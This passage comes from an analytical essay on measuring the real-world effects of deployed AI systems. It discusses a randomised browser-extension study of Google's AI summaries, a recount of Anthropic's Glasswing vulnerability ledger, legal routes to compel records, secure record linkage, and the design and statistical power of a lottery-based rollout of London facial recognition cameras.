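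They also had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, because the browsing records contained only addresses. Google may have shown a different page in March. If these errors were random, they would make the gap look smaller than it was.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension in January 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension deleted Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google doesn't publish its rules for when a summary appears. Agarwal and Sen didn't need those rules, because Google still decided which searches would get a summary and the extension recorded each decision before deleting the summary.

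| Searches | Clicks per search, summary visible | Clicks per search, summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The summaries therefore reduced clicks by 38% when they appeared. The second row is a useful check because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small difference there is within the range of chance. More than 95% of participants in the two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have behaved differently because of the experiment.

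This result doesn't directly contradict Google's claim about total clicks. Summaries appeared in about 42% of the searches, so a loss of 0.23 clicks per search on those means about 16% fewer clicks across all searches. Total clicks would still hold steady if people searched about 18% more. Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches, but their two-week study was too short to show whether summaries gradually lead people to use Google more.

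Summaries were also less common when Google made the claim. In Pew's data they appeared in only 18% of searches. If the effect per search was the same, total clicks would have been about 7% lower than without summaries, a drop that modest growth in searches could easily offset. Like the Metropolitan Police in Croydon, Google compared one year with the year before, and in both cases the system was already in use during the earlier period. Americans had been seeing some summaries since May 2024.

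The evidence does count against Google's claim about quality. In a later article for ProMarket, a website run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked through to websites stayed about as long, and returned to Google about as often, with summaries as without them. Google's figure could still be correct for all its users, since average quality may have risen for other reasons, but the experiment gives no sign that the summaries raised it.

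The great advantage of this method is that anyone who can recruit users and write a browser extension can use it without waiting for a company's permission. It works less well on phones, where people mostly use apps that an extension can't alter. The participants were also paid volunteers who used Chrome on a computer. In their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 people.

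The method also fails if people notice the change and dislike it. A third group in the experiment got Google's chatbot-style AI Mode for every search, and many removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. The researchers treat that group's results as exploratory, since those who stayed probably liked AI more than those who left.

Websites can provide their own visitor records instead. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used public Wikipedia data to compare traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages. The summaries first appeared in the United States, but many readers of English Wikipedia live elsewhere, so the comparison probably understates the effect on searches that showed a summary. It also assumes that traffic would have followed parallel trends across languages if the summaries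 had not been introduced.

### Recounting Anthropic's list of software flaws

A public ledger lets outsiders check a company's totals without asking it for data. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find security flaws in software. It publishes a ledger of flaws in open-source projects. The volunteers and staff who have to fix these flaws are called maintainers.

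Anthropic can't describe a flaw publicly before the maintainers have had time to fix it, because attackers could use the description. It first publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can repeat the calculation once the details are public. If Anthropic had changed the details in the meantime, the hash would be different. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the list of findings is complete.

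Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, recounted the ledger in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports these counts for 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
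| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of the roughly 5,100 findings they had received, or about 4%. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity instead compared the 217 fixes with Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings and called the result a "staggering failure". That total consists of candidates, most of which nobody has checked, and it includes flaws that maintainers couldn't fix because they hadn't heard about them.

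On the same website, Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes. It counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, or 12% of those reported. Anthropic doesn't explain why only 217 of the ledger's entries are marked fixed. One possible reason is that the ledger shows a fix only once the details are public.

The choice of count also affects the trend. Garrity found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and November. Anthropic's own count of patches rose by 208 from the September figure of 421 reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). A mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026) quotes the company's figures for May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By Anthropic's count, the share patched doubled in five months while the number of reports tripled, so patching has continued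 but remains far behind discovery.

Anthropic attributes much of the backlog to a shortage of people who can check the findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000. It also warns that patches take a long time to create, so the number of patches lags behind the number of reports.

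Garrity has better grounds for questioning how many of the reports are worth a maintainer's time. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside security firms it engaged were real. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It excludes the 3,225 findings, 63% of all those reported, that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without this review. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by November and rejected 19. That is only one project, but it shows why the 94.2% shouldn't be applied to every report.

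Severity ratings are another weak point. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Even a perfect ledger would measure activity more than effect. The aim of finding flaws is to prevent attacks, and VulnCheck points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers fixed them before attackers noticed. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how soon someone else would have found each flaw. The ledger contains a little evidence on this, such as 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

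Outsiders can check a company's totals only by counting what it chooses to list, and the company can change its definitions. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws duplicated others on its list. It disclosed the correction, but a reader who compared the October and November totals without knowing about it would misread the trend.

### What the law can compel

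If nobody publishes the records, the law can sometimes force a deployer to release them. Most legal powers apply to documents that already exist. Researchers can estimate an effect from those documents only if the documents record both the treatment and the outcome.

Almost anyone can file a public records request, and these requests have produced some of the best evidence about policing. The Markup obtained Plainfield's crime predictions, and Topper and Ferrazares obtained Chicago dispatch records that showed slower responses to emergency calls. Both requests produced evidence of effects because the police held those records. The emails that 404 Media obtained about Flock's research showed how the company chose its sites, but couldn't show whether the cameras worked.

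Freedom of information laws normally cover public bodies, not private companies. A police force can refuse a request if disclosure would harm an investigation or reveal a supplier's trade secrets. In Britain it can also refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of staff time, so asking for an existing database table is more likely to succeed than asking for a new analysis.

Government auditors can usually see confidential records and interview staff. In 2021, Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts and found that police had documented evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of them. This is useful for understanding how the alerts were used, but it doesn't show whether shootings fell. Auditors mostly check whether an agency followed the rules and spent money sensibly. They could commission an impact study, but few have the staff for it, and elected officials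 may influence their budgets.

A contract can prohibit evaluation of an AI product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The school got the ban removed at the last minute. US federal agencies have to test high-impact AI before using it and monitor it afterwards, so they shouldn't accept such a term. Ho and colleagues argue that older laws on measuring the performance of government programmes also support this kind of evaluation.

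Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to private companies, but only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, the company must provide internal data for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, children or media pluralism, or on measures to reduce those risks.

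The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, mention the results of companies' own tests of new features as data that researchers can request. Companies often run these tests by showing a feature to randomly chosen users, so the results can be direct evidence of effects. Google may well have such results for its summaries. But Article 40 doesn't entitle a researcher to order a new experiment, and the company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Article 40 also doesn't help with police cameras, hospital software or driverless cars.

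The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand the evidence behind advertising. American law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and claims about health or safety generally need scientific evidence. A company can therefore break the law by advertising an effect it never tested, even if a later study confirms the effect. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text.

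The FTC could use this power to get the data behind many vendor claims. For example, if Flock's claim about a tenth of reported crime counts as advertising, the agency could ask for the 123 survey responses behind it. The FTC can't demand a study that doesn't exist, but it can stop a company from repeating an unsupported claim. It often keeps what it collects confidential, and it has no such authority over a city police department.

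CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Incident files may show what a company knew and whether its public statements were honest, but they probably won't show whether its safeguards reduced harm.

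### Linking records without publishing them

Deployers often have legitimate reasons not to publish their records. A hospital can't put patients' names online, and publishing where gunshot sensors are would help people avoid or damage them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists poor sharing of data and incident information among the main obstacles to monitoring AI in use. But researchers don't need their own copy of the records, and they rarely need the software's code.

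In a secure data room, approved researchers analyse records on a computer system they can't copy from. Staff check each table before it leaves the room and remove any that could identify a person, such as a count of one patient in a small town. Britain's Office for National Statistics already runs such a service for government data. Staff can apply the same check to trade secrets, such as sensor locations or customer names. Researchers can then publish the estimated effect and its confidence interval without revealing these secrets.

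A third party can link records held by two organisations, such as a clinic's records of which patients saw a doctor who had an AI assistant and a hospital's records of which patients it later admitted.

1. The clinic and the hospital each give every patient a random code, and send only the codes and identifying details to the third party.
2. The third party matches the patients and sends the data room a list of paired codes, without names.
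3. The clinic sends the data room its codes with the treatment record, and the hospital sends its codes with the admissions.
4. Researchers join the two records using the paired codes.

The third party never sees anyone's treatment or admissions, and the researchers never see names. The clinic doesn't learn which of its patients went to hospital and can't remove bad outcomes from the hospital's file. It could still leave patients out of its own file, so someone should check the number of patients it sends against another source, such as its appointment or billing records.

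Matching errors can also bias the result if they are more common in one group than the other. Suppose 100 patients in the control group and 80 in the AI group went to hospital, a 20% reduction. If the third party misses a tenth of the admissions in both groups, the counts fall to 90 and 72, and the reduction is still 20%. But if the AI assistant changes how doctors record names, and the third party misses a fifth of the admissions in the AI group as a result, the counts are 90 and 64, and the reduction appears to be 29%. The third party should therefore report, for each group, the share of patients it matched.

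## Building the test into a rollout

Linked records can't undo a deployer's choice of where to run a system. Chicago put gunshot sensors in its most violent districts first, and no later analysis could fully correct for that. A deployer can avoid this problem with little extra effort before it switches a system on, because it has to install the system in some order anyway and can draw that order by lot. Before the launch, there are also still sites without the system to compare with, and staff can still record how things work without it. The supplier still wants the contract, so it has a reason to agree to hand over data.

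The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guide to evaluating public programmes, warns that small changes in a programme's design, such as the order in which it reaches different places, can decide whether an evaluation can answer its main questions.

### Waves drawn by lot

In a stepped rollout, every site gets the system eventually, but a lottery decides when. With three waves, it looks like this:

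| Sites | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | On | On | On |
| Wave 2 | Off | On | On |
| Wave 3 | Off | Off | On |

In the first six months, researchers compare wave 1 with the other two. In the next six, they compare waves 1 and 2 with wave 3. They compare sites over the same months because more sites have the system as time passes, so a general fall in crime would otherwise look like an effect of the system. Once wave 3 starts, no sites without the system are left for comparison. The last wave should therefore wait at least as long as the effect takes to appear.

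### A lottery for London's cameras

In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* set out a plan to put fixed facial recognition cameras across the West End and Soho by December. From 2027, the force would work with councils to choose more high-crime areas. Foot's *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (2026) reported that the central London plan involved dozens of cameras. The force did not announce an evaluation, and Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (2026) reported that the force had not set a limit on the number of locations.

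It is probably too late to draw lots for Oxford Street. In late October, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), citing the *Daily Mail*, reported that police were preparing to run cameras there over Christmas, and that parts of the street would close to traffic at about the same time. A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the closure or of any extra officers. In late 2025 the Mayor of London said that policing in the West End had doubled, and that this had helped to cut thefts by 25%. The Metropolitan Police's *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI* describes how the force is also expanding its use of drones and of AI that analyses video evidence.

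The areas planned for 2027 are a better opportunity, because in June the force had not yet chosen them. Suppose the force and the councils list 40 high-crime sites across London. A trial could then work as follows.

1. The force confirms that it could install cameras at every site on the list, with a suitable lamppost, power and the council's consent. Nobody adds or removes sites after the draw. If a site's cameras arrive late, the site stays in its original group for the analysis, since the sites with delays may differ from the rest.
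2. An outsider sorts the sites into 20 pairs with similar crime and similar earlier use of facial recognition, then tosses a coin for each pair. The winner gets cameras in July 2027 and the other site in January 2028.
3. The main outcome is the number of thefts, robberies and assaults that victims report within 120 metres of the planned camera positions, at any hour, from July to December 2027. The baseline is the same six months of 2026. The count leaves out offences that officers discover themselves, such as breaches of court orders, because the cameras are meant to find more of those.
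4. The buffer zone is the ring between 120 and 300 metres from the cameras, as in Medellín. Researchers count the same offences there and report the total for both zones, which would show whether crime had merely moved.

Camera positions at different sites have to be at least 600 metres apart so that the buffers don't overlap. Forty buffers with a radius of 300 metres cover more than 11 square kilometres, so most of the sites would have to be outside the West End.

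The force also has to decide what happens at the late sites while they wait. Campbell-Lange reports in *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’* that police made 34 facial recognition deployments in Westminster in 2025 and scanned more than a million faces. If the vans keep visiting the late sites, the trial will measure only what fixed cameras add to vans. If the late sites have no facial recognition but get the same number of officers for the same hours, the trial will measure what the technology adds to the officers, which the Croydon pilot couldn't show. This second option would use a lot of police time. At the Croydon pilot's rate, 20 early sites would need 480 operations in six months, or two to three a day, and the late sites would need as many patrols.

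The force says it will move cameras when new hotspots emerge. During the trial it would have to leave them in place, because moving a camera to a street that has just had a bad month would bring back regression to the mean.

Even with a lottery, the comparison can understate the cameras' effect. If cameras at an early site lead to a prolific thief's imprisonment, the late sites may benefit too. This could matter in London, since many of the offences linked to the Croydon arrests took place elsewhere.

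### How many sites the trial needs

Suppose each site would have about 150 of the chosen crimes in each six-month period. The analysis uses the logarithm of the ratio of each site's later count to its earlier count. Chance variation in the counts gives this logarithm a variance of about 1/150 + 1/150, or 0.0133.

Sites also change for local reasons, such as a nightclub closing. Assume that this underlying change has a standard deviation of 10% between sites, so that about two thirds of them would be within 10 percentage points of the average change without cameras. This adds 0.10², or 0.0100, for a total of 0.0233. With n sites in each group,

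standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.0233 / n)

With 20 sites per group, the standard error is 0.048. As in the patrol trials, an 80% chance of a significant result requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.135 on the log scale. Since e^(−0.135) is 0.87, the trial can detect a fall of about 13%.

To find the number of sites needed to detect a 10% fall, turn the formula around:

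n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.0233 / (ln 0.9)² ≈ 33

The force would therefore need about 66 sites in total. To detect the 10.5% fall that the Metropolitan Police reported for Croydon, it would need about 60.

| Sites per group | Smallest fall the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 33 | 10% |
| 139 | 5% |

An analyst who pooled the 3,000 crimes in each group of 20 sites and ignored the differences between sites would wrongly conclude that 20 sites per group were enough to detect a 10% fall. The number needed is 33. It would drop to about 16 if each site had ten times as many crimes, and rise to about 75 if the underlying spread between sites were 20% instead of 10%.

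Before the draw, the force can estimate the spread from its own records by calculating the same logarithm for every candidate site over two earlier periods and finding the variance across sites. If the variance were 0.0233, subtracting the 0.0133 due to chance would leave 0.0100, which is a spread of 10%. A longer baseline would also help the force detect smaller falls. With 300 earlier crimes per site instead of 150, it could detect a fall of about 12% using 20 sites per group.

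Suppose crimes then fall from 3,000 to 2,600 at the 20 early sites and from 3,000 to 2,900 at the late sites. The ratio is (2,600/3,000) / (2,900/3,000), or 0.90, so the cameras cut crime by an estimated 10%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 18%. Looking only at the early sites would have shown a fall of 13%.

### When there are only a few sites

The force may not have 40 sites. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the force plans cameras in six more areas of London in the coming year. If three of the six get cameras early, there are only 20 ways to choose them. Even if all three early areas did better than all three late ones, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance in two of the 20 draws, or 10% of the time. The trial could therefore never reach the usual 5% significance level, however well the cameras worked.

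One solution is to divide each area into smaller sites, provided they are far enough apart. Another is to include several police forces in the same test. The Home Office plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50, according to Local Government Lawyer. It could draw lots to decide which forces get the 40 new vans first.

The force could also randomise days instead of places. The cameras run only while officers are present, so it could plan its operations as usual and toss a coin on the day to decide whether to switch the software on. This would work even in the West End, and it would show how many more arrests the same officers make with the software than without it. Randomising days is less useful for measuring effects on crime. Six areas with 150 crimes each in six months have about five crimes a day between them, so by the formula for the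 patrol trials, a trial would take about 600 days to detect a 10% fall. It would also miss lasting effects, because a thief in prison is absent whether the software is on or off that day.

To find out how many wanted people it would have caught anyway, the force could leave a random half of the lower-risk people off the watchlist for some months and compare how many people in each half officers arrested by any means. This would show the watchlist's effect on arrests but not on crime. It would clearly be wrong to include people wanted for rape or other serious violence in the test.

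If officials insist on putting cameras where crime is worst, they can rank the sites and set a cut-off in advance. Researchers can then compare sites just above the cut-off with those just below it, which are likely to be similar. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs plenty of sites near the cut-off. With only two or three sites, the best option may be to use a synthetic control with several years of earlier data and state clearly how wide the margin of error is.

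### What to settle before the first site goes live

Preregistration means publishing which outcomes a study will measure, and how it will analyse them, before the results are known. For the London trial, the plan would name the 40 sites, the distances, the dates, the offences and the statistical model. It should also give the smallest fall in crime that would justify the cost. Without a preregistered plan, the force could report whichever offence fell most, as it did with violence against women and girls in Croydon. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they have. For example, Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment had fewer participants than planned.

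Preregistration doesn't oblige a supplier to hand over data, so the buyer needs to put that and other conditions in the contract. The time limits in the table are only examples.

| Contract term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| The supplier installs the system in the order drawn by lot and reports any delay within a week. | The easiest or most promising sites go first. |
| The buyer owns a log of when the system ran at each site, with clock times, software version, settings and watchlist size. | Nobody can tell which crimes happened while the system was on. |
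| The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change that could affect results, except urgent security fixes, and updates every live site on the same day. | The result mixes two versions of the product without anyone knowing. |
| A named analyst who works for neither party receives the treatment and outcome records directly. | The buyer or supplier removes bad results or chooses a favourable method. |
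| The analyst publishes within six months of the last data, whatever the result. The buyer and supplier have 28 days to point out errors but cannot block publication. | Only favourable studies appear. |
| The buyer can cancel the remaining sites at an agreed price once the results are out. | The buyer pays for the whole rollout before knowing whether it works. |

The last term is safer than paying the supplier according to how far crime falls, which would give the supplier a reason to influence how crimes are counted.

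These terms restrain the supplier better than they restrain the police, who could agree with the supplier to waive them. A funder can make the police accept them too. The force drew up a funding document for fixed cameras in the West End before scaling back that plan and starting with Croydon, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. It is now discussing funding with business groups, including New West End Company. Any of these funders could withhold the money until the force publishes a plan for the trial.

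### What British guidance asks for

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), which accompanies the Treasury's Magenta Book, tells evaluators to consider experiments first and rule out only those that are not feasible or appropriate. It argues that officials can usually control who has access to a digital system and when. They can therefore randomise access, its timing, or encouragement to use the system. The guidance suggests randomising the timing if a department already plans a gradual rollout.

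It also tells departments to collect baseline data before the rollout and describe exactly what the comparison group gets. It recommends consulting an ethics committee and checking whether effects differ between groups of people. Evaluators should name the AI model and explain how staff used it, because a result for one model may not hold for the next.

The 2026 Magenta Book, which covers all kinds of government programmes, asks departments to estimate the evaluation budget in the first business case and to settle by the final one who is responsible for access to data. It encourages "Test and Learn", in which teams try parts of a programme on a small scale and quickly improve them. But it warns that this does not replace a robust evaluation of the whole programme, which may still need a randomised trial. The new edition also recommends preregistering evaluation plans and sharing code, according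 to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, publishes guidance for forces called *Impact evaluation*. The guidance calls a randomised trial the most robust method. For higher-risk tools, it advises forces to consider an independent evaluator, such as a local university. It asks them to share the results whatever the outcome. For tools that save time, it suggests tracking what staff did with the hours saved, which most of the productivity studies didn't do.

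Two parts of the College's advice are weaker. It advises evaluating impact after a force has decided to extend a tool, when the force may already have chosen the sites. It also suggests persuading the supplier to pay for an independent evaluation. That is reasonable if the supplier has no say in who does the analysis, which outcomes are measured or whether the results are published, but the College's page doesn't mention those safeguards.

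All of this is advice, and the Magenta Book is written for central government, not police forces. There seems to be no public count of how many AI projects have followed it. The AI guidance says that few impact evaluations of AI had taken place by 2025. The larger of the two government evaluations of Microsoft Copilot had no control group, and the other included a comparison only for set tasks. However, both trials ran before the current version of the guidance.

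Under the College's guidance, a chief constable weighs a tool's risks against the benefits shown by a completed evaluation. The Metropolitan Police have not followed this sequence, at least in public. The force announced the West End expansion without publishing the Croydon evaluation it had promised in January.

The problem probably extends beyond Britain. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that leaders everywhere have to make decisions about AI without reliable evidence of its effects in their own organisations. They propose shared trials in which large online panels use commercial AI products. Such trials could show how people use a chatbot, but not whether cameras reduce crime on a street.

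### Objections to testing during a rollout

In a stepped rollout, most of the waiting would happen anyway, which weakens the most common objection, that withholding a useful system is unethical. The Metropolitan Police can't put facial recognition cameras in every high-crime area in the same month, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who waits. Nobody knows whether the cameras prevent crime, so the areas that wait may be missing nothing. Some people would rather wait. Foot reports that the civil liberties group Liberty wants the police to pause facial recognition until Parliament has passed a law on it.

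But a lottery can prevent fewer crimes than equipping the worst sites first, because it sends some cameras to places that need them less. Suppose the 20 worst sites have 200 crimes each in six months, the other 20 have 100 each, and cameras cut crime by 10%. Equipping the worst 20 first would prevent 400 crimes in that time, while a lottery would prevent about 300. The force could reduce this loss by equipping the few worst sites immediately and leaving them out of the trial, or by giving high-crime sites better odds and adjusting for this in the analysis. The argument also fails for software that could reach everyone at once. In that case the trial itself causes the delay, and the organisers need to show that there is real doubt about the benefit.

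A trial can't settle whether the police should scan the faces of everyone on a street, even if it shows that crime falls. In April 2026, the High Court upheld the force's policy on facial recognition, but the case concerned individual operations, and the court did not finally decide how the law applies to permanent cameras. Big Brother Watch plans to appeal. If a later ruling stopped the cameras halfway through a trial, the trial would no longer follow its plan, so the analyst should state in the preregistration what they would do in that case.

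Slow trials are a serious problem for some products because AI models change every few months. METR's trials with software developers, for example, first found that AI slowed developers down, then within about a year suggested that it saved them time. Trials of an AI office assistant can be faster, because the software can assign access at random within a day and some outcomes appear within weeks. A buyer can also test the service as a whole, including its updates, since that is what it pays for. To measure the effect of an important update, the supplier can release it to a random half of the sites first.

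Facial recognition's effect on crime probably depends more on where the cameras are and what officers do after an alert than on the software version. In other cases, a result may be out of date by the time it is published. A deployer can measure a system's continuing effect by keeping a small random group without it, but this fails if people refuse to work without AI, as some of METR's developers did.

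The hardest objection to answer is that a null result hurts officials. The head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, has already said of facial recognition that "it works". A trial could embarrass him if it found no effect, and he may gain little if it found one. But a null result is valuable to the public, because if it comes after the first 20 sites, the force can cancel the other 20 and spend the money on something else. Officials can make a null result easier to accept by saying before the trial that they don't know whether the technology works, and by announcing what they will do in either case.

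A trial can be too small to detect a real effect. Even if cameras cut crime by 10%, a trial with 20 sites per group would have about a 40% chance of finding no significant effect, and newspapers might then report that the cameras had failed. Publishing the confidence interval helps, but adding sites is better. An official who is already confident that the system works still has little reason to start a trial, so whoever pays for the system will usually have to require one.
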